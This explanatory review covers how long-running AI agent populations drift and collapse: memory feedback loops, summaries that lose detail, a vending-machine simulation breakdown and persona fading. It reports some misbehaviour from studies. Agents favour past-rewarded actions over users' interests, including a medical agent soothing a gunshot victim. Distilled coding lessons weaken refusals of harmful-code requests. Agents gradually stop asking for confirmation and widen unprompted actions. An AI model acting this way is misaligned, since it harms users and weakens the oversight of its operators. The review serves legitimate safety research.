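# Behavioural drift and collapse in long-running populations of AI agents

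## What are persistent agent populations, and what counts as drift or collapse?

A persistent agent population is a group of AI agents that share an environment and keep memory or other state over a long run. One example is the AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest started with four agents working two hours a day. A little over a year later, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day, with a group chat, email and shared documents, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The behaviour of such a population might change over time, possibly for the worse, whereas a chatbot that resets after answering a question will behave much the same from one day to the next.

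Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that developers normally don't change after release. Everything else that shapes an answer must be in the context window, the text the model can process in a single call. That text usually opens with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the agent's role, tools and rules. *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. It lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, which an agent that works for months will still fill.

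The programmer Simon Willison thinks engineers have finally settled on a definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program assembles the context, which is the text given to the model, and the model responds with text that requests an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction, which replaces the accumulated text with a summary when the context window is nearly full. It also describes agents keeping notes in a file outside the window and reading them back later.

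The AI Village loop has both features. Each session starts with a prompt containing the agent's identity, current goal, recent chat and memory file. The model chooses one action at a time, and after 40 actions the agent has to write down whatever it will need later. When the memory file grows too long, the agent summarises it (memory consolidation), and the next session starts from the shortened version.

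Persistence depends far more on what survives between sessions than on how long an agent runs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, sets three conditions: the same agent must be recoverable after a restart, it must keep durable state of its own that it can change, and that state must feed into later actions. An agent that wakes once a day and reads yesterday's notes qualifies, but one that runs around the clock and wipes everything between requests does not. *Artificial Id* (2026) also distinguishes persistent operation from long tasks, since an agent can work for days on one objective and then end. The distinction matters for safety testing because you can learn a good deal about every later copy of an agent that resets by testing a fresh one, but much less if the agent can use its notes from March to justify an action in June.

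### Smallville and Project Sid

The prototype is Smallville, a simulated village of 25 agents described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The agents ran on a version of ChatGPT whose context window could not hold an agent's whole history, so the system had to select which parts of that history to include in each prompt.

Every agent has a memory stream, a timestamped list of sentences recording what it did and observed. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries:

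score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry is created; cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. For relevance, the program turns the entry and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes how closely they point in the same direction. It rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the top entries into the prompt as will fit. Each retrieval resets the recency score, so an entry that the program retrieves often remains easy to retrieve, whether or not it is still true.

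Reflection and planning also write to the same stream. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The model reads the latest 100 entries, generates three questions about them, retrieves memories relevant to each question, and writes general conclusions with pointers to the evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. Planning produces a rough outline of the day, then breaks it into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus would eat lunch at noon and again at 12:30 and 1.

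A Valentine's Day party shows how a memory becomes an action. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a party at her cafe on 14 February from 5 to 7 p.m., stored as a sentence in her memory stream. When her friend Maria came into the cafe on the 13th, the program retrieved Isabella's memories relevant to the encounter. The model used them to write Isabella's side of the conversation, in which she asked for help with the decorations. The program then stored the conversation in Maria's stream as an observation. Maria's starting description included a crush on Klaus, and the program bases what an agent says to someone on its memories of that person. Maria invited Klaus that night, and both were at the cafe at 5 the next day, though the researchers had scripted only the party idea and the crush.

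Agents often failed to recall or act on what they had been told. By the end of two game days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about Isabella's party, but only five of the 12 her invitation had reached attended. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest when asked but had never added the party to their plans. Another agent, Tom, retrieved his intention to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but not the memory of being told about the party, so he said he was not sure one was happening.

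Something like drift appeared even within two days. Other agents kept offering Isabella ideas that did not fit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions had made the agents too agreeable. The anecdote is suggestive, but it involves only one agent and has no measured starting point.

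*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, moved the idea into the video game Minecraft and gave each agent ten concurrent modules so that it could talk, plan and move at once. The populations were much bigger, with 50 agents in the studies of social relationships, 500 in a study of how memes and a parody religion spread, and more than 1,000 in runs that overloaded the server and left some agents unresponsive. But the runs were short. The 50-agent societies lasted a little over four hours, or 12 days in the game, and the experiments on jobs and taxes lasted 20 minutes each. The 500-agent findings come from a single run of about two hours. Neither Smallville nor Project Sid ran long enough to show how such a society behaves after two weeks.

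### What counts as drift

Drift is a sustained, unintended change in behaviour from a measured baseline. A claim of drift needs a baseline, taken early in the run or from a fresh copy of the agent, a measure, such as the share of actions that break a rule, and a time span over which the change persists. Let *b* be the baseline value, *m(t)* the same measure at time *t*, and *s* the spread across repeated tests of a fresh agent. There is evidence of drift when the gap between *m(t)* and *b* becomes clearly larger than *s* and stays that way.

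Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this pattern in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They simulated deployments of 50 to 200 sessions and, at set checkpoints, asked the agents questions with known answers, without letting the test alter the agents' memory. Across about 400 runs, accuracy generally fell as sessions accumulated, even though the model weights never changed. The rate of decline differed between memory systems.

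Other authors use "drift" differently, which makes results hard to compare. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), "state drift" is the error of acting on an outdated version of a fact even though the information the agent needs is in its context. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) compares an agent's steps with the set of faithful ways to carry out its task. Drift begins at the step after which the run no longer matches any of them. Because this definition measures drift against correct performance, even a single short task can contain it. The paper also points out that an agent may get back on course for a few steps and then leave it again, so one good measurement is weak evidence of recovery. This applies to long runs too.

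Several things can be mistaken for drift. The most common is probably random variation, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this "baseline behavioural drift". The name is misleading, because the variation need not move behaviour in any direction over time, but the paper makes a sound case for measuring it first. If fresh copies of an agent break a rule in anywhere from 2% to 6% of their actions, a rate of 5% on day ten is not evidence of drift.

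A fixed bad disposition is easy to mistake for drift. If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of its actions throughout a month, its cumulative violations climb steadily, but it has not drifted because the rate has not changed. Adequate testing before release could have found the problem, and wiping the agent's memory would probably not fix it. An agent whose rate rose from 1% to 4% over the same month has drifted, even though it has fewer violations in total.

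Useful adaptation is also a sustained change. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights an external memory of which attempts had succeeded and what corrections followed. With Mistral Large, these agents succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only consult a fixed set of documents. The designers wanted this change, so it is not drift. But a curve of behaviour over time does not show whether a change was intended, and the same process can produce both useful adaptation and drift. Ding and colleagues cite work in which routine interactions gradually weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation and widen what it does unprompted. Such an agent might well score better on speed.

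A population's behaviour can also change because the vendor has updated the underlying model. Most developers reach a model over the internet, and *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper, points out that a hosted model's behaviour can change while the user's code and prompts stay the same. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests one token of output and tracks the probabilities the model assigns, which is enough to detect a single step of further training. When the operator makes the switch, Zhu and colleagues' approach is even better, because it compares the population with a second copy run without the switch. If behaviour changes abruptly across a whole population, researchers should suspect a model update before they look for an explanation in social dynamics.

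### Where the change is carried

If an agent behaves differently in week six than in week one, something must have carried the change forward. The most immediate candidate is the text in its own context and memory. *Project Sid* gives an example in which someone asks an agent what it is eating, and the model gives the plausible answer "a bagel", though the agent has no food. The answer enters later prompts, and the agent stops looking for something to eat. Deleting the text would in principle undo the damage, but Ding and colleagues note that deletion often removes only the original record and leaves its content in summaries the system made from it.

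A change can also persist in other agents and in the shared environment. In another example from *Project Sid*, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Separate parts of Abby handle conversation and action, so she agrees but goes exploring instead, and Bob sets off to mine as if he had the pickaxe. Clearing Abby's memory at that point would not correct Bob's mistake. In a larger population, the error may also remain in chat logs and shared documents, where a reset agent can pick it up again.

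Retrained weights are the remaining carrier, and the rarest in deployed agents. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that retraining is rare because benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights, and they no longer apply once the model changes. Some systems do retrain, and repeated training on model output risks model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and then quality declines. Wiping memory does not reverse this, so the operator needs the old weights.

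These differences suggest a test: emptying one agent's memory while leaving the agent in the same surroundings. If the agent returns to baseline and stays there, its own saved text probably carried the drift. If it returns to baseline and then drifts again, its surroundings become a more likely source, though the agent could also be rebuilding the same bad memory unaided. Putting the reset agent in a fresh population would help distinguish between these two explanations.

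### What counts as collapse

Collapse is more severe than drift. A population collapses when it loses a function, or diversity, and does not recover without help. Losing a function means the agents can no longer do something they did before, such as keep accurate records or finish shared work. This can be hard to notice because the models still write well. Zhu and colleagues describe agents that still answer fluently after the exact value that mattered has been lost from memory.

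Loss of diversity means that agents, or their ideas, become alike. *Project Sid* measured the spread of jobs in a village by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents in each job. Thirty agents spread evenly over six jobs score 2.58 bits. If 25 of them become farmers and the other five jobs keep one agent each, the score drops to about 1.04, and if everyone farms it is zero. The project found more uniform jobs in villages whose agents lacked a module for tracking other agents' intentions, but this was a difference between designs, not a decline over time. Starting with varied characters does not guarantee diversity. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that a model's training may pull different characters toward the same socially acceptable answers, and say that researchers need to measure this directly.

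Extinction means that all the agents in a population die, so it can happen only in environments where agents can die. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), an agent dies if its energy runs out or the others vote to remove it. How often extinction happens therefore depends partly on how harsh the designers made the rules. A population can also keep every member alive and get nothing done, so the number of surviving agents is a poor substitute for the other measures.

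"Unaided" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A population that stops working on day 12 of a 15-day run may have collapsed, or it might have recovered without help given another week. Extinction is the only clear case, because no agents are left to recover.

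## Why can a growing memory make an agent worse?

An agent that runs for weeks takes thousands of steps, so even a small chance of error at each one matters. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 300 steps in a row all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with probability *s* when each step succeeds with probability *p*:

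*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At 99% reliability, an agent has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the figure is 693.

The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that a single mistake ruins the task, but many agents can notice and fix mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per step of entering an error state, such as working from a wrong stock count, and a 10% chance per step of leaving it. If *x* is the share of time it spends in error, entries and exits balance when 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.10*x*, which gives *x* = 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. The agent gets most of the way to that level in 20 steps and then stays there, so it is unreliable but no worse after 300,000 steps than after 300.

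The result changes if mistakes lead to more mistakes. If the chance of entering an error state is 1% plus a tenth of *x*, the balance rises from 9% to about 27%. With three tenths of *x*, it rises to 68%. Over a long run, the outcome therefore depends on whether errors cause new errors faster than the agent repairs them. Memory can cause this feedback because it carries the text of earlier mistakes into later prompts.

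### Long contexts dilute instructions

A growing context can lead an agent to break a rule that is still in its prompt. When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. As logs, emails and old tool results pile up, the instructions at the top may get a smaller share of the weight. *GenericAgent* (2026) adds that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from its beginning or end.

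Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of length with a task that needs almost no skill. They gave the model a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, so the context was long but free of errors. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, stayed almost perfect.

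Dilution therefore seems to have decreased considerably as models have grown. But a hundred one-word turns are a tiny fraction of what an agent accumulates in a month, and they don't include irrelevant material such as unrelated emails.

### Agents copy their own mistakes

A second problem appeared in the same task, and using larger models did not solve it. When the models had to answer without writing out any working, nearly all of them got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A wrong total from an earlier turn can't explain this drop, because a turn counted as correct whenever the model added the right amount to its previous total.

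To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues wrote made-up histories in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, although the extra errors did not make the context longer. They call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a transcript full of bad sums most plausibly continues with another bad sum. The three large models that had coped well with a correct history also got worse when the history contained errors.

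Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better. With thinking on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 hardly changed even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models more to solve the task than to continue the text. The setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and the models did not refer back to their previous answers. This is the clearest case of an effect that newer methods have reduced. The improvement may not carry over fully to a persistent agent, which often has to rely on its own notes. For example, an agent that wrote yesterday that it had paid a supplier can't work out from scratch whether that was true.

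Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs outside the adding task. The researchers read annotated failures from three sets of agent tests and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) looked like self-conditioning. In one, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are shares of failed runs, not all runs, and the judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it has no better idea.

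### Retrieval brings back bad examples

Clearing the context does not help if a retrieval system puts the same mistake back into it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that kept past tasks and their own answers as examples for later tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Most of the experiments ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

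When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer usually resembled the stored answer too. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored answer is right. When the stored answer is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. The system then stores the new answer too, so the agent has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task.

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every case than when they kept a small, fixed set of correct examples. The health-record agent's accuracy was 13.0% with everything stored and 16.9% with the fixed set, and the driving agent's success rate was 32.5% with everything stored and 40.5% with the fixed set. The network agent scored about 60% either way. An agent that gets six answers in seven wrong fills its memory mostly with errors, so storing everything is bound to look bad. A more capable agent would store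 a much higher proportion of correct cases.

Still, one comparison by Xiong and colleagues shows the feedback directly. They ran a second version of the driving agent that retrieved the same past cases but with the correct answers filled in. When the system stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. Task difficulty can't explain this, since both versions faced the same tasks.

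A record of past success can also mislead an agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put what had scored well before over the interests of the user or the business. A medical agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the seven models and GPT-5 the least, so general ability did not guarantee safety. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows how agents respond to a misleading record, but not how often they build one up themselves.

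### Summaries lose detail and harden guesses

An agent eventually has to shorten its notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its whole collection of lessons after each task. The test used AppWorld, a set of tasks involving simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. After one more rewrite, the notes were 122 tokens long and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes at all. The paper calls this context collapse. This was a single case study, so it shows that one rewrite can destroy the lessons of 60 steps, but not how often this happens.

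Summaries can also remove doubt. Suppose an agent notes that a supplier has delivered on Tuesday twice, so Tuesdays may be reliable. The next summary shortens this to "usually delivers on Tuesdays", and the one after that to "delivers on Tuesdays". The agent now plans around a rule, and nothing in its memory shows that the rule is based on only two deliveries. The AppWorld case measured lost detail and did not measure this effect.

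A mistake in an agent's stored rules can return after the rule containing it is deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a process they call error reproduction, in which an agent follows a mistaken rule, the system records what the agent did, and the model later draws a new rule with the same mistake from that record. To test for this, they flagged stored rules associated with lower success, then traced each new rule's ancestors, meaning the rules in the agent's context when it produced the records behind the new one. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could cause both rules to be bad, and Wang and colleagues accept that the pattern does not establish a cause.

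The better evidence comes from comparing two versions of an agent that could both write guidance for the current task. The only difference was that one stored the guidance for later tasks and the other discarded it. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 92.7% when it kept it. Qwen's gap was smaller partly because it was close to the maximum score, but its gap was also smaller on WebShop, where neither model was near the maximum.

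Even so, agents usually did better with memory than without it, and raw records of past attempts usually helped more than rules the agent drew from them. Averaged over the three models and three sets of tasks that Wang and colleagues used, agents succeeded 40.6% of the time with no memory, 49.0% with stored rules, and 53.5% with raw records. The clearest decline over time came when Llama-4-Scout had both kinds of memory, especially on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks. On the same tasks, Gemma 4 did better with both kinds than with any other method.

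Lessons an agent draws from one kind of work can affect its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Shao and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of software repairs and distil strategies from them, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights were the same throughout. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent's own lessons caused the change or whether any long block of coding advice would have had the same effect.

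Full rewriting can also cause problems for stronger models. In tests with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the average AppWorld score from 54.2% to 58.9%, but lowered accuracy on financial questions from 73.3% to 69.5% when the method had no correct answers to learn from. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

### How a vending business falls apart

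*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows a breakdown from start to finish. It put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. An agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. The prompt held the latest 30,000 tokens of history, and the agent could save notes in three kinds of database. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

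Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, against $844 for the one human who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Failed runs tended to go wrong through the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent acted that morning as if the goods had arrived, when they were due later in the day. Its attempt to restock produced an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent announced that it had closed the business, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. When the program prompted it to continue, it replied that there was no business to run.

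The delivery mistake was trivial, and most of what followed built on the agent's own earlier messages. This looks a lot like self-conditioning, but we can't be sure from the transcripts because nobody removed the mistaken messages from the history to see whether the agent would have recovered.

A full context window does not fully explain why sales stop. Across nine models, the average day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.167) with the average day the window filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for about 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. This fits the idea of dilution, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely.

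Some runs recovered. An agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and by message 970 it was begging for something else to do. Around message 1,080, it noticed from the date of an old email that its goods had arrived and went back to selling. If the run had been stopped at message 1,000, it would have been recorded as a collapse.

Backlund and Petersson published these results in February 2025, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. *AutoVend* (2026) lists two successors to the test: Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, and an Arena in which several agents, each with one machine, compete.

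### Does the decline come in phases?

Taillandier and colleagues suggest that long simulations go through three phases. At first, agents keep to their instructions and their behaviour varies only at random. Once the history outgrows the context window, the system has to retrieve fragments of it. It picks them by similarity of meaning, which is a poor guide to what caused what or which promise came first, and the agents' commitments begin to shift. Later, agents summarise their own summaries, and different characters come to resemble the underlying model's default.

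This is a hypothesis, and Taillandier and colleagues have not measured any of the phases. They also propose a half-life for persona drift, the point at which an agent's average adherence to its assigned character falls to half its initial level. They expect the half-life to depend closely on how much history fits in the context before summarising starts, but they give no measured half-lives.

Parts of the sequence are plausible. Experiments have shown that misleading retrieved cases and destructive rewrites can each do damage, although in separate systems and over much shorter runs. The *Vending-Bench* correlation is some evidence against a close link with the size of the window, but that program cut off old text instead of summarising it, and the correlation involves sales rather than character. Adherence may also have no half-life, because if agents repair some of their lapses, it could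 level off at, say, 80% of its starting value.

### Which remedies work?

Most of the tested remedies control what enters memory or what stays there. The table gives success or accuracy with and without each one.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store only answers that match the correct one | Xiong and colleagues, health records | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Store only answers that a language model approves | Xiong and colleagues, health records | 13.0% | 31.4% |
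| Delete cases with a poor record, judged by correct answers | Xiong and colleagues, network attacks | 63.3% | 67.7% |
| Delete cases with a poor record, judged by a language model | Xiong and colleagues, network attacks | 60.7% | 53.1% |
| Edit individual notes, with no full rewrites | Zhang and colleagues, AppWorld | 56.9% | 70.3% |
| Discard guidance after each task | Wang and colleagues, Llama-4-Scout on WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |

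Selective storage has the largest effect, but it works best when the right answer is known, and a working agent rarely knows it. A language model can instead judge what to store. For the driving agent, using a model as judge did better than storing everything (37.0% against 32.5%) but worse than the fixed set of correct examples. A stronger judge may help. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new rules before Qwen3-Coder-Next could store them, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%.

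Deletion comes in two forms with different risks. The system can delete cases that it seldom retrieves, which mainly saves space. When correct answers controlled which cases were added, this cut the health-record agent's memory from 1,012 cases to 302 without lowering its accuracy. The system can also delete a case if the agent has done badly on tasks that used it as an example. This is dangerous with a poor judge, because the system may delete good examples and keep bad ones. In the network test, deleting cases this way with a poor judge made the agent perform worse than it did with no deletion.

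Incremental editing deals with context collapse. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the notes as a list of separate items, each with a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. The model generates additions to the list and ordinary code merges them, so no single model call can erase the rest. The method also tolerates occasional bad advice well. On a financial labelling test, a deliberately harmful update at one step in five lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Harmful updates at every step lowered it to 66.7%, below the 70.7% the model scored with no notes. But careful editing can't supply missing information. When the method had to learn during the same test without correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

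Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents should build up detailed lessons, while Wang and colleagues conclude that agents should keep the raw records and write fresh guidance for each task. These positions are closer than they sound, because lessons seem worth keeping when the agent gets reliable feedback, such as code that either runs or fails, and when nothing rewrites them all at once. But Wang and colleagues did not test the incremental method, so there is no direct comparison. Their approach had the highest average success, at 59.9%, but it does not completely break the feedback loop, since the records still include what an agent did under bad guidance.

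Resets remove the text that an agent might copy. In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B lasted longer the fewer past turns it could see. Resets suit this task unusually well because the next answer depends only on the latest total and the new word. An agent with unpaid invoices and promises to keep would lose track of them after a reset. Telling the models to recheck their work was less effective. It helped Gemma 3 at first but filled the context sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

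An agent can forget more safely if something else keeps the facts. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their contexts grow, includes a technique in which code processes tool results and passes only the final answer to the model. For simulations, Taillandier and colleagues recommend going further and having ordinary software track balances, stock and commitments and check each action before it takes effect. Such software would have shown the vending agents that their goods had not arrived, but Taillandier and colleagues do not measure how much it helps. The agent also has to consult the record. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never looked one up.

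## How does one agent lose its assigned character?

An agent can get its facts right and still stop acting like the character its developer intended. That character usually has two layers. Training gives a commercial model the default personality of a helpful and fairly cautious assistant. The developer may then add a role in the system prompt, such as a strict auditor. Persona drift can therefore mean that the auditor turns back into an ordinary assistant, or that an ordinary assistant turns into something else. A remedy for one kind of drift can make the other worse.

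### Eight rounds with LLaMA 2

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One prompt might tell the chatbot to always be joyful, and the other to reply in French. After eight rounds, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe question (for example, what a tourist should do in London) and had the model answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French.

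On average across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less. It also gradually began to follow its partner's prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was getting a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation went on. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token context and 2.5% in a 4,000-token context, and the share would fall smoothly with every new token. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Context length alone does not explain that pattern, so the other speaker's text seems to matter too.

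To test the idea, they raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrank the other weights so that the total stayed at 1. With *k* = 0.8, a share of 5% becomes 9.1%. The model then kept to its prompt better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. This fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra attention to the prompt would probably reduce drift whatever its cause. Repeating the system prompt worked better late in the conversation but used up context. Both models tested for drift, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, date from 2023, so the eight-round figure doesn't show how quickly a current model drifts.

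### What the usual measure misses

A short program can check for French, but not for whether an agent still sounds like a strict auditor. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use a more general measure. They put a probe question to the agent before the conversation and again at turn *t*, turn both answers into embeddings, and compute the cosine distance between them:

drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*Aₜ*))

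*A*₀ and *Aₜ* are the two answers, and *E* is the embedding model. The result is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the answers diverge in meaning. The measure works for any character and doesn't require a human judge.

But the number shows only how far an agent has drifted, not in which direction. An auditor that has become lax and one that has become fanatical could both score 0.2. The measure can also miss a small change of wording that reverses a policy. An embedding model may well place "I never approve a claim without a receipt" close to "I approve a claim without a receipt". A harmless change of style, however, raises the score.

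Some of the change may also be appropriate. Luo and Laban asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivations, and a client ought to feel differently after twenty messages with a good adviser.

A probe also tests how an agent describes itself, which may not match how it acts, and its actions matter more when it works unsupervised. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models answered direct questions in character throughout but drifted out of character in free conversation.

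Luo and Laban also found a simple way to reduce drift. Their program stores each message under its speaker's name, then relabels the transcript for each agent so that its own lines appear as "self" and the other agent's as "partner". On most probes, this lowered drift slightly compared with an ordinary chat history, by at most 0.042 on the distance scale. It had a much larger effect on echoing, in which an agent takes over its partner's role. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of sampled conversations with the ordinary history, depending on the models, and in none with relabelling.

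Part of what looks like a fading character may therefore be confusion about who said what. That can't explain all of it, because Li and colleagues had already arranged each transcript from the agent's own point of view, and LLaMA 2 still drifted.

### Assigned roles fade towards the default

When two models talk to each other, the effect of the conversation's length is mixed with the partner's influence. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, separated the two by writing the user's side in advance. They gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and others were series of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. They cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history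 to the full conversation, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut.

The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue. A language model acting as judge gave lower marks over time for style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character, and the marks fell further when the user asked for ordinary help. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's profile and towards those the same model gave with no character. By the last round, a program that searches for word patterns found 41% fewer that distinguished the model with a character from the model without one. The characters faded less in larger models, but they faded even in the largest.

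None of the dialogues filled the context window. Gemini 2.5 Flash's longest used 87,000 of a possible million tokens, and the character description was in the system message throughout. Taillandier and colleagues expected this slide towards the default once agents were summarising their own summaries. In these dialogues it happened with the whole transcript still in context, so summarising can't be a necessary cause.

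The fading made the models safer. At the start, a model playing Lestat was more willing to answer harmful questions than the plain assistant. Gemma 3 initially answered a question about causing pain in Lestat's character, but refused the same question after 102 rounds of interview. Monitoring only for harmful output would have shown an improvement, even though the agent was losing its assigned role.

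The difference between interviews and ordinary requests is probably the most important result for persistent agents. Agents in a working population spend their time on tasks and seldom discuss who they are, and characters faded most under those conditions. A hundred rounds would be a very long chat with a person, but an agent could complete that many in a day.

### The Assistant Axis

A model can also drift from its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each token a model processes, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in space and check whether different characters occupy different regions.

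The researchers began with 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response expressed the role. The researchers dropped the responses that didn't and averaged the activations over the rest to get a single point for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

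They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant sat almost at the edge of the second group. To get a direction they could reproduce in any model, they subtracted the average of the role points from the assistant's point:

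*v* = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations across fully played roles)

The direction *v* is the Assistant Axis. To track the model's state through a conversation, the researchers average the activations over each reply and project the average onto *v*, which gives one number per turn. A high number means the model's internal state resembles its default, and a falling number means it is moving towards other characters.

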